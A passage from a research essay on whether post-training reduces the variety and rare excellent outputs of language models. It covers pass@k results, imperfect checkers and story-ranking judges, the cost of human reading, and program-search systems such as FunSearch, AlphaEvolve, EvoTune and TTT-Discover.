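| Same request, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% | 97.8% | 92.2% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% | 95.0% | 92.0% |

Adding probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. For this kind of question, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives little reason to prefer verbalized sampling over asking for a long list.

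With both kinds of prompt, a tuned model can still produce many answers that it would seldom give if asked for only one. Studies that repeat a single request may therefore overstate what training has removed. But giving many different simple answers doesn't show that a model can still write an exceptional story. Asking for a list is also impractical for long proofs, because a single attempt can take thousands of tokens.

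### Does every gain have a price?

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* argues that no change to the training recipe can avoid the loss. The proof assumes that each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, as in the example with algebra and geometry. The strategies' shares must add up to 100%, so using one strategy more often means using another less often, and problems that require the less-used strategy become harder to solve. Under this assumption, requiring that performance not fall on any problem also rules out any gain in pass@1.

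The result follows from the assumption but fails under small changes to it. The paper includes a counterexample with three strategies and three kinds of problem. Two of the strategies are specialists. Each always solves its own kind of problem, solves the other specialist's kind 90% of the time, and solves the third kind half the time. The third strategy solves the first two kinds 96% of the time and always solves the third. Shifting attempts from the specialists to the third strategy, in the right proportions, raises average success without lowering the success rate on any kind of problem.

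A more basic objection is that a language model's method can depend on the problem. In the earlier example, a model that recognised the five geometry problems could use geometry on those and algebra on the other 60, which would raise both pass@1 and pass@64. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the model uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. Real models partly adapt to the problem, but they also tend to reuse methods from one problem to another.

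*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* reports no training experiments and relies on Zhou's published results for its main example. In those results, the anchored model beats both ordinary GRPO and the base model at every number of attempts measured, up to 256. The paper interprets this to mean that ordinary GRPO was inefficient and that the loss from anchoring appears beyond 256 attempts. That is possible, but someone who draws 256 attempts loses nothing on average from anchoring, and nobody has measured the later loss, so it can't be used as evidence for the theorem.

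Researchers can also separate the gain in accuracy from the loss of variety without any new training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by GRPO, using 120 AIME problems. The researchers ran both models together. They took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

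| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Trained model's choices at disagreements | 18.4% | 67.5% |

The combination kept about 90% of the trained model's gain in pass@1 and solved more problems at 256 attempts. It also did better than a simple compromise between the two models. When the researchers mixed whole responses from each to reach a similar pass@1, the mixture solved only 61.45% of problems at 256 attempts. Running two models at every step takes a lot of compute, so the method is more useful for diagnosing the problem than as a product. But the result suggests that much of the loss of variety in ordinary RLVR was unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

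For RLVR, the evidence points to particular recipes as the cause, especially those that use few attempts per problem, continue after accuracy has stopped improving, and train the model only on its own solutions. Some loss may be hard to avoid because every update changes shared parameters, and the model lost a few problems even with the curriculum. In preference tuning, the main cause is what gets rewarded, so a better algorithm alone would not remove it. Neither cause applies to all post-training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently make outputs too similar. Depending on the model and the data, it can leave them more or less varied than the training examples.

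## Whether a rare excellent output has value if nobody can pick it out

Changing a model's training to keep its rare good outputs is worthwhile only if someone can find those outputs. A sceptic can argue that usually nobody can:

1. A user benefits only from outputs that someone reads, runs or uses in some other way.
2. Nobody can use a thousand outputs for one task, so a selector has to choose among them.
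3. No affordable selector would choose the excellent output much more often than chance would.
4. The excellent output therefore almost never reaches the user.
5. A model that never produces it serves the user practically as well, and better if its typical outputs have improved.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that rare excellent outputs can't be picked out, which is false in some fields. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows. If one attempt in 10,000 is a valid proof, the checker will find it without anyone reading the rest. Program-search systems also rely on automatic scoring.

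A base model's ability to write rare excellent drafts has some value even if nobody can pick them out yet, because a better selector could be built later, provided someone keeps the base model.

The argument also leaves out training. If a checker finds one good proof, developers can add it to the training data, and a later model may write proofs of that kind regularly. The developers generate the thousands of failed attempts only once, and every later user benefits. But this still requires a reliable checker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a checker that accepts wrong answers will also put them in the training data.

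### A checker that passes 1% of wrong answers

Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and one answer in 1,000 is correct. Out of 100,000 answers, it passes all 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. Drawing more answers doesn't change this share, and neither does repeating the same check, because a wrong answer that passed once will normally pass again.

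| Correct answers among all answers | Correct answers among accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

A checker that works well for a model that is right one time in ten may therefore be unreliable for a model that is right one time in 1,000. For 90% of the accepted answers in the first row to be correct, the checker could accept only about one in every 9,000 wrong answers.

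The 1% checker is still very useful to someone who will read what it accepts, because it reduces the number of answers they would have to read for each correct one from about 1,000 to about 11.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this problem in a paper first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, kept those that passed the benchmark's usual tests, and then ran a much more thorough set of tests on them. The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on one attempt, so even unlimited attempts could not have closed the gap.

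They also calculated how many attempts would be best if wrong programs caused harm. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong program that passed the usual tests lost points. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to try at all. Early attempts solve the easy problems, so later ones go to the hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

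This is a serious difficulty for the base model's lead at large k, because that lead also comes from problems the model rarely solves. But Stroebl and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, not base models with tuned ones. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests could remove much of it.

Tests can also reject correct answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the tests for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, at least one of those solutions failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Someone who needs any working program can keep sampling until one passes, but someone hoping for an unusual solution may be worse off, because an unusual solution seems more likely to give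 a correct output that the tests don't accept.

### Finding a correct answer without choosing it

*Large Language Monkeys* shows how large the gap can be between producing a correct answer and picking it out. Brown and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant make 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. They compared pass@k, which they call coverage, with three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key. One took the most common answer, another took the answer that a reward model scored highest, and the third took the answer with the most votes after weighting each vote by its reward model score.

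| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

The extra 9,900 attempts produced a correct answer to about 20 more problems, but the best selection method got only about one more right.

Voting stalls because it picks the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If 1% of attempts give the correct answer and 30% give the same wrong one, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy approaches a fixed limit as the number of attempts grows. Weighting votes by a reward model's scores raises the limit if the model scores correct solutions higher on average. In this example, though, correct solutions would need more than 30 times the weight of the wrong ones for the correct answer to win.

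Better selection looked possible, at least on easy problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K and found that more than 90% were sound. Fifteen came from problems that the model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. Eleven of those were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. A selector that could follow the reasoning could therefore have used its soundness as evidence that an answer was correct.

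Coverage can also overstate how many excellent outputs there are to find. Pythia-160M, a tiny base model, answered 0.27% of the MATH problems correctly with one attempt at each, but with 10,000 attempts it produced at least one correct answer for 57% of them. Many of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, which a careful selector ought to reject.

Repeated sampling was much more useful when tests could be used to select an output. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, one of DeepSeek's coding models fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code, but removing those problems barely changed the result.

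Language models can now check reasoning in detail, as they did for Wen and colleagues in 2026, which makes them a promising way to pick out rare excellent outputs. But that study combined the models' verdicts with the answer key, so its results don't show how often a model judging without the key would choose a wrong answer.

The advantage a perfect selector could recover also looks smaller than it once did. In Yang's 2026 re-test, the starting model led DeepScaleR and ProRL at 128 attempts by much less than it trailed them on a single attempt. The starting model would be the better choice only if a selector could find nearly all of its rare successes.

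### Ranking drafts with an imperfect selector

For stories, a selector's errors are a matter of degree. In the invented example of story drafts, the base model had a mean score of 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the tuned model had a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. With perfect selection, the base model's best draft overtook the tuned model's, on average, at about 13 drafts each.

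Now suppose that the selector's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality for both models. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the draft it ranks first has an expected quality of

mean + 0.5 × standard deviation × m(n),

with m(n) defined as before. The models are now equal when 4 + m = 6 + 0.4m, so m has to be 3.33 instead of 1.67. That takes about 1,400 drafts. At 1,000 drafts, the selector's choice has an expected quality of 7.2 for the base model and 7.3 for the tuned one, although the best base-model draft in the pile should score about 10.5.

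A correlation of 0.5 may sound respectable, but it means that the selector picks the better of two random drafts only 67% of the time. The general formula is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The overtaking point is extremely sensitive to it:

| Correlation with quality | Better of two drafts chosen | Base model overtakes at about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | tens of millions of drafts |
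| 0.50 | 67% | 1,400 |
| 0.66 | 73% | 100 |
| 0.77 | 78% | 40 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 13 |

Even modest improvements in selectors could therefore make a large difference, if quality really follows these curves.

### How well automatic judges choose stories

The 73% and 78% in the table match two results in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. The story with more upvotes counted as the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best ready-made judge, agreed with the upvotes 73% of the time. The best judges trained for the study, using 43,827 other pairs, agreed 78% of the time.

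These figures don't establish that the real overtaking point is 100 or 40 drafts. LitBench leaves out pairs of stories with similar numbers of upvotes, so choosing between the stories in its pairs is easier than choosing between two random drafts. Its stories are also human-written, while best-of-n requires choosing among many drafts by the same model.

Fein and colleagues also tested that, with much less success. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories per prompt for 40 prompts, and one of their trained judges ranked the stories. Crowd workers preferred the judge's top choice to its bottom choice only 56.4% of the time. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a selector with a correlation of 0.5 with a reader's taste should have won about 97% of these comparisons, and a win rate of 56.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05.

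The paper presents this result as support for the judge, but the advantage is slight. The judge may not be the only reason for that, since readers disagree with each other and the drafts, written by two tuned models, may have been too alike for anyone to have a clear favourite.

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave judges a harder task, called StoryRMB, which was to pick the best of four stories. Random choice would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, was right 66.3% of the time. The best existing reward model, a type of model trained to score outputs, reached 49.7%. Brown and colleagues had used the same model on mathematics. Xia and colleagues trained a new reward model, StoryReward, that reached 75.0%. However, other language models had voted on most of the "best" stories before people checked them, so the scores partly measure agreement between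 models.

StoryReward also did well in a best-of-16 test. A tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. StoryReward's choice ranked above the older reward model's choice in 69% of cases and below it in 22%. StoryReward was clearly better at selecting stories than the older model, but its choices may still have been well short of the best of the 16.

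Some of the best evidence from expert readers comes from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), in which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a reward model on AI-written passages that professional writers had edited. A language model then produced 20 edits of each of 100 new drafts, and the reward model chose one edit per draft. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the reward model's choice.

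The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. Experts agreed with the reward model's ordering 66% of the time overall and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. Selection helped with these edits. However, the random edit had to score at least as high as the original, so it wasn't a random draw from all 20.

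Models that judge writing well on one test tend to do poorly on others. The reward model built by Chakrabarty and colleagues was right on 74% of the pairs in their own collection of writing tests but only 24.0% of the time on StoryRMB, slightly worse than random choice. The LitBench judge scored between 47% and 54% on four of the five tests in Chakrabarty and colleagues' collection, where random choice would get 50%. It scored 67% on the fifth, the only one that compared human writers with each other.

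A reward model can also score highly by recognising AI writing, which doesn't help it choose among drafts when a model wrote all of them. On pairs of human and AI-written text, the reward model trained by Chakrabarty and colleagues was right 99.8% of the time, but Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, was right every time.

### Whether selectors reject unusual drafts

A selector trained to predict average ratings could do so perfectly and still reject the rare excellent drafts. Suppose every reader gives a competent story 6 out of 10, while a strange one gets 10 from a fifth of readers and 4 from the rest. The strange story averages 5.2, so the selector would always choose the competent one. This is the right choice for someone who has to please everybody. An editor looking for a story that some readers will love would want a selector trained on the editor's own choices, or on how many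 readers give a story top marks.

Zhang and colleagues proposed raters' bias towards familiar text as a cause of lost variety, and selectors could have the same bias. Xia and colleagues' results show some signs of this. Existing judges did much worse when the best story was human-written. GPT-4o was right 73.3% of the time when the best story stood out mainly for its fluency, but 63.7% when it stood out mainly for its creativity.

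*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. Models from two 7-billion-parameter families each judged stories written by the other family. Training made the stories considerably more predictable but barely changed which stories the models chose as better. In the main estimates, training raised no judge's chance of choosing the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. Even for the pairs of stories that differed most in predictability, the data are consistent with a rise of at most about five points.

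The trained judges also could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order when asked which was more creative. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Every judge passed this test when asked which was better. A user who wants unusual drafts therefore can't safely ask a small model to pick the most "creative" one.

Unusual drafts may also lose for good reason. In a follow-up, the two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing how predictable each story was. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. But another less predictable story scored 4.5, and the researchers thought it was better and more creative than its partner. A useful selector would have to reject the three and keep that one. Eight pairs are too few to show how often such stories occur.

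Average preference can favour originality. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the Reddit pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many of the losers felt dry. StoryReward was most accurate on the stories that stood out for creativity, at 78.8%.

None of this shows whether a selector can recognise a one-in-1,000 story. The three best-of-n tests used pools of 16, 20 and 64 drafts, all written by tuned models. Exceptional stories are, by definition, rare in a selector's training data. Many losing stories in LitBench had close to 10 upvotes, the minimum for inclusion, and a winner needed only 14. A judge trained on such pairs learns mostly to tell ordinary stories from slightly more popular ones.

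### What reading costs

A careful human reader avoids some of these problems but costs much more. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $100 for ranking ten sets of three short passages, or about $3.33 per passage. At that rate, having one expert judge 1,000 drafts for a single prompt would cost about $3,300. The editors of *I Am Code* spent months reading 10,000 poems.

Counting this cost can reverse the choice of model even if the reader is perfect. In the worked example, suppose reading each draft costs the equivalent of 0.05 points of quality. The best plan is then to read about 18 drafts from the base model or about 8 from the tuned one, and either plan leaves about 6.7 points after subtracting the cost of reading. The tuned model is the better choice if reading a draft costs more than 0.05 points, and the base model is better if it costs less. At $3.33 a draft, the two models break even when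 an extra point of quality is worth about $67.

A selector and a reader can do much better together than the selector alone. Suppose the selector with a correlation of 0.5 sorts 1,000 drafts, and a perfect reader chooses the best of those it ranks highest. The approximate expected quality of the reader's choice is:

| Drafts the person reads | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the selector's first choice) | 7.2 | 7.3 |
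| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| All 1,000 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Reading five drafts is enough to put the base model clearly ahead. A selector therefore only has to get a few very good drafts onto a list short enough to read. The sceptic is wrong to assume that it has to identify the excellent draft by itself.

This depends on the selector judging exceptional drafts at least as well as ordinary ones. In the example, the best of the base model's 1,000 drafts has about a 30% chance of making a shortlist of 20. If the selector marked that draft down for being unusual, by one standard deviation of the selector's scores, the chance would fall to about 5%.

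## Program-search systems that depend on varied samples: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Program-search systems can reliably identify their best outputs, which readers of poems can't. A language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and only the best program counts. Almost every sample can fail without doing much harm, but the system depends on the rare sample that leads to a record. Losing the upper tail should therefore hurt these systems more than most. The best-known systems of 2025 and 2026 use tuned models, though their builders would have good reason to use base models if post-training removed that tail.

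### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system best known for its work on the cap set problem. The problem uses an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, where lines wrap around the edges. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three on a line. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025) estimates that there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of them.

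FunSearch looks for a program that builds a large cap set. A person writes a skeleton that starts with no points and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that gives each point its priority. The search begins with a function that treats all points alike, then repeats these steps:

1. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. It picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
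2. It puts both programs into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and adds the heading of a third version with no body.
3. The language model writes the missing body.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise scores it by the size of its cap set.
5. A working program joins the island that supplied the prompt.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Islands stuck on a poor approach therefore don't use up samples indefinitely, and different approaches have time to improve on the other islands before one takes over.

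FunSearch also protects variety within an island. It groups programs that get identical scores on every test input, then draws a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature. A group that scores 1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. The temperature falls as the island fills up, then jumps back to its starting value.

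This is the same exponential weighting as in the formula for ideal reward training, with 1/T in place of β. But FunSearch can reverse the concentration by raising the temperature, because the database keeps exact copies of the weaker programs until the island is reset. A model that has almost stopped writing a certain kind of program has no stored copies to sample from.

### Four successful runs out of 140

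FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). Only four of 140 runs found the larger set, so at that rate 24 runs would give about an even chance of finding it. The results in the FunSearch paper required on the order of a million samples.

Success was much more common on a related task, building "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. On one version, 60% of runs found a set of the maximum possible size. Every run on admissible sets improved the best lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then noticed a symmetry in one of the programs and restricted the search to symmetric sets, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. *X-evolve* later raised it to 2.2203.

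The sampler was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned on a large body of code. It is unclear from Codey's description whether Google had also trained it to follow instructions, so calling it a base model would be a guess. The prompts would have suited a base model, since completing a half-written file is very close to what a model learns to do in pretraining.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better, slower one and found their results "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM" as long as it had seen enough code. However, *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that the team couldn't find the same admissible sets with a different language model. So the choice of model mattered for at least one result, but two code models from different developers differ in too many ways for this to be evidence about post-training.

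### Building a record in small steps

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the language model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Most of its useful suggestions improve only slightly on the programs already in the database. The search reaches a new record by keeping each small improvement and prompting the model for another.

Suppose a record-setting program requires ten improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of making each one when the prompt contains the result of the previous one. If a single sample had to contain all ten, with the same chance for each, it would succeed about once in 10²⁰ tries. A search that saves each improvement and builds on it would need about 100 samples per improvement, or 1,000 in all.

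If post-training raises the success rate to 0.1 on nine of the steps but lowers it to one in 100,000 on the tenth, the tuned model needs about 90 samples for the nine steps and about 100,000 for the tenth. The base model would finish about a hundred times sooner, even though its success rate is ten times lower on the other nine steps. The locked problems that Yang found in mathematics could hurt a program search in this way. Separate islands would help only if another route to the record avoided the difficult step.

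The example assumes that every improvement raises the score. If the first nine changes had no effect until the tenth was in place, the scores would provide no basis for keeping them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with graded scores, and they exclude theorem proving because a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof. On problems like that, a model still has to produce something excellent in one attempt, so losing the upper tail would matter more.

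### AlphaEvolve and its tuned samplers

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It can edit programs of hundreds of lines, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch, and its prompts can include instructions, research papers and the results of earlier programs. At each step, it draws a program to improve and several others as inspiration, asks a language model for specific edits, applies them, and scores the result.

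AlphaEvolve sampled from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, both finished assistants rather than base models, and it relies on their assistant training. An example prompt tells the model to act as an expert software developer and return its edits in a strict search-and-replace format, instructions a base model would probably follow much less reliably.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger language models, while FunSearch didn't benefit from larger ones. The drop in samples doesn't measure the effect of post-training, because the prompts, programs and search procedure also changed. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuned models can't contribute anything new to a search.

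AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which used an algorithm from 1969, took 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by making 15 successive changes to its starting program, which is consistent with the idea that a search can build an excellent program from modest steps. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best construction known for about 75% of them and beat it for about 20%.

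Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, followed this with a trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including bounds for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction.

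These trials are good evidence that tuned models can supply ideas for new records, but weak evidence about whether tuning removed better ideas. When AlphaEvolve only matches a record, the record may already be the best possible, or the sampler may never have produced a change that would beat it.

### Where the variety comes from

AlphaEvolve keeps changing the prompt instead of relying on thousands of different answers to the same one. Each prompt contains a different selection of earlier programs, and users can supply alternative wordings for AlphaEvolve to choose among at random. A language model also suggests new instructions, which AlphaEvolve stores in a separate database and improves over time. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time to one prompt may still give many different answers when the prompt varies.

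The database combines islands with a method inspired by MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by features other than their main score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. A long, complicated program then competes only with other long, complicated programs, so it can survive even if a short one scores higher.

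Extra scoring criteria help for a similar reason. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several measures often improved results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to work differently, so showing them to the model leads to more varied proposals.

Finally, AlphaEvolve combines two models. Flash is fast and produces many candidates, while Pro is slower and produces fewer but better ones. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as using Flash for breadth of ideas and Pro for depth. Even if each model produces a narrow range of candidates, the two ranges may differ.

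Novikov and colleagues tested several of these components by removing them one at a time:

| Component removed | Matrix multiplication | Kissing number |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of earlier programs | Worse | Worse |
| Problem-specific context in prompts | Worse | Worse |
| Instructions written by the model | Worse | Not tested |
| Editing of the whole file | Worse | Not tested |
| The larger model | Worse | Not tested |

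The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve raised the best lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Each curve is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

The first row is the most relevant to the upper tail. The models in that test always received the same starting program, so any advance had to come from a single edit to it. The same models did better when they could build on earlier programs, so the search procedure added something that repeated sampling alone didn't. The last row is harder to interpret because removing Pro removes both a stronger model and the mixture of two models. The result therefore doesn't show how much variety the mixture added.

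*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open system and gives clearer evidence about the search procedure. Its tests included packing circles into a square with the open coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B. Versions that relied on inspiration programs alone beat AlphaEvolve's score, but versions without them never did. Results also depended on the MAP-Elites grid and on how programs moved between islands. The language model was the same throughout, so these differences must have come from the search.

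The choice of language model had a mixed effect, and none of the models compared was a base model. Qwen scored very slightly higher than a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on two circle-packing problems (2.63598 against 2.63597, and 2.93956 against 2.93950). The Gemini mixture did better at packing circles into a rectangle and hexagons into a larger hexagon.

### EvoTune trains the sampler during the search

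FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the language model unchanged. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoTune, which trains the model on the programs it has found so far. If reward training always made excellent outputs rarer, EvoTune's training should have made the search worse.

EvoTune first runs a search much like FunSearch's. After a set number of rounds, it pairs better-scoring programs with worse ones written for the same prompt and trains the model on these pairs with a version of DPO. The improved model then continues the search. The tests used three small instruction-tuned models, and each result is an average over ten runs.

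The table shows the average gap between the best 50 programs and the reference solution after 22,400 samples, first for search alone and then for EvoTune. Lower is better. The goal in bin packing is to fit items into as few containers as possible, in the travelling salesman problem to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and in flatpack to cover a grid with small blocks.

| Model | Bin packing | Travelling salesman | Flatpack |
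|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.35 → 3.73 | 2.565 → 2.554 | 0.148 → 0.126 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.60 → 3.12 | 2.583 → 2.551 | 0.125 → 0.115 |
| Granite 3.1, 2B | 3.33 → 3.18 | 2.534 → 2.504 | 0.111 → 0.105 |

Training helped in all nine cases. It also increased the number of different scores among the programs found, which is a rough measure of variety because programs with the same score count as one.

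Surina and colleagues report that nearly every training run raised the average score, but improving the top 50 programs, or the single best one, required more careful tuning. To keep the model's programs varied, they penalised it strongly for departing from its starting point, trained it on good programs from all stages of the search, and began each round of training from the original model instead of the latest one.

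They also changed the direction of the KL penalty. With p for the starting model's probabilities and q for the trained model's, the usual and alternative penalties are

reverse KL = Σ q log(q/p), and forward KL = Σ p log(p/q).

Suppose a starting model uses two approaches equally often, and training reduces one of them to 0.1% of attempts. The reverse KL penalty is then 0.69 and the forward KL penalty is 2.8. If that approach falls further, to one attempt in a million, the reverse penalty hardly changes, but the forward penalty rises to 6.2. Forward KL therefore heavily penalizes abandoning an approach that the starting model often used. In a test with Llama on bin packing, forward KL led to better programs and more distinct scores than reverse KL, although both beat the search without training.

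Forward KL could help preserve several common approaches, but it gives almost no protection to rare ones. If the starting model used an approach once in 1,000 attempts and training makes it a thousand times rarer, the forward KL penalty is only about 0.006. EvoTune instead protects good rare programs by saving them in its database once it has found them.

### TTT-Discover trains for one excellent answer

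In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single problem until it produces one excellent solution. Their system, TTT-Discover, starts from gpt-oss-120b, a tuned reasoning model that OpenAI released openly. Each problem takes 50 training steps of 512 attempts each and costs about $500.

They warn that ordinary reinforcement learning can settle on safe, high-scoring attempts. Like the max@k methods, their objective favours the highest rewards:

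J = log E[exp(β · R)],

where R is the reward and E is the average over attempts. Suppose that one model always scores 6, while another scores 4 on 99% of attempts and 10 on the rest. Their average scores are 6 and 4.06. With β at 2, dividing J by β to return it to the original scale gives 6 for the consistent model and about 7.7 for the erratic one, so training would favour the erratic model. With β at 1, the consistent model would still be slightly ahead.

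A large β makes training unstable early on, and a small β gives too weak a signal once improvements become tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting solution. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

To choose which earlier solution to build on, TTT-Discover gives each solution s the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Here Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has achieved, P(s) is higher for solutions with a better rank, n(s) counts how often the search has expanded s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c sets the strength of exploration. A solution's bonus grows while the search expands other solutions, so the search eventually returns to it. Because Q uses the best reward instead of the average, repeated failures don't lower Q for a starting point that once led to an excellent result.

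Yuksekgonul and colleagues report new records with TTT-Discover on almost every problem they tried. One was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the aim is to prove the lowest possible upper bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best human bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. For one graphics-processor task, TTT-Discover also wrote code that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

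These gains show that reinforcement learning on an already tuned model can produce record-breaking outputs. But TTT-Discover trains the model on one problem and saves the best solution as soon as it appears. Nobody needs the model afterwards, so it doesn't matter if it can no longer solve other problems. That loss would matter in a general assistant, so TTT-Discover's success doesn't show that ordinary post-training preserves rare good answers.

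### The missing comparison of base and tuned samplers

The systems differ in how much training their samplers had received before the search began:

| System | Sampler | Earlier post-training | Trained during search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Codey | Fine-tuning on code | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Finished assistants | No |
| EvoTune | Small Llama, Phi and Granite models | Instruction tuning | Yes |
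| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | Finished reasoning model | Yes |

None of the experiments described here replaces a tuned sampler with its own base model while keeping the rest of the search the same. EvoTune comes closest because it compares a model before and after reward training, but the model was already tuned before that training, which used the same task as the search.

A fair comparison would give each model a prompt format that suits it, because AlphaEvolve's instructions would put a base model at a disadvantage, while FunSearch's unfinished code might favour it. The problem should also be new, since any model trained after FunSearch's publication may have seen its record-breaking cap-set program, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out.

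The eight-dimensional cap set would also be a poor test because success is so rare that comparing samplers would take many runs. If one sampler succeeded in 3% of runs and another in 6%, an experiment would need about 750 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A task on which most runs make some progress, such as bin packing, would need far fewer, but its results would mainly reflect common improvements rather than the rare ones in question.

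### GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős problems

Much more heavily tuned models have since solved open problems that require a complete proof. On September 1, 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, whose proof checker acts as the selector.

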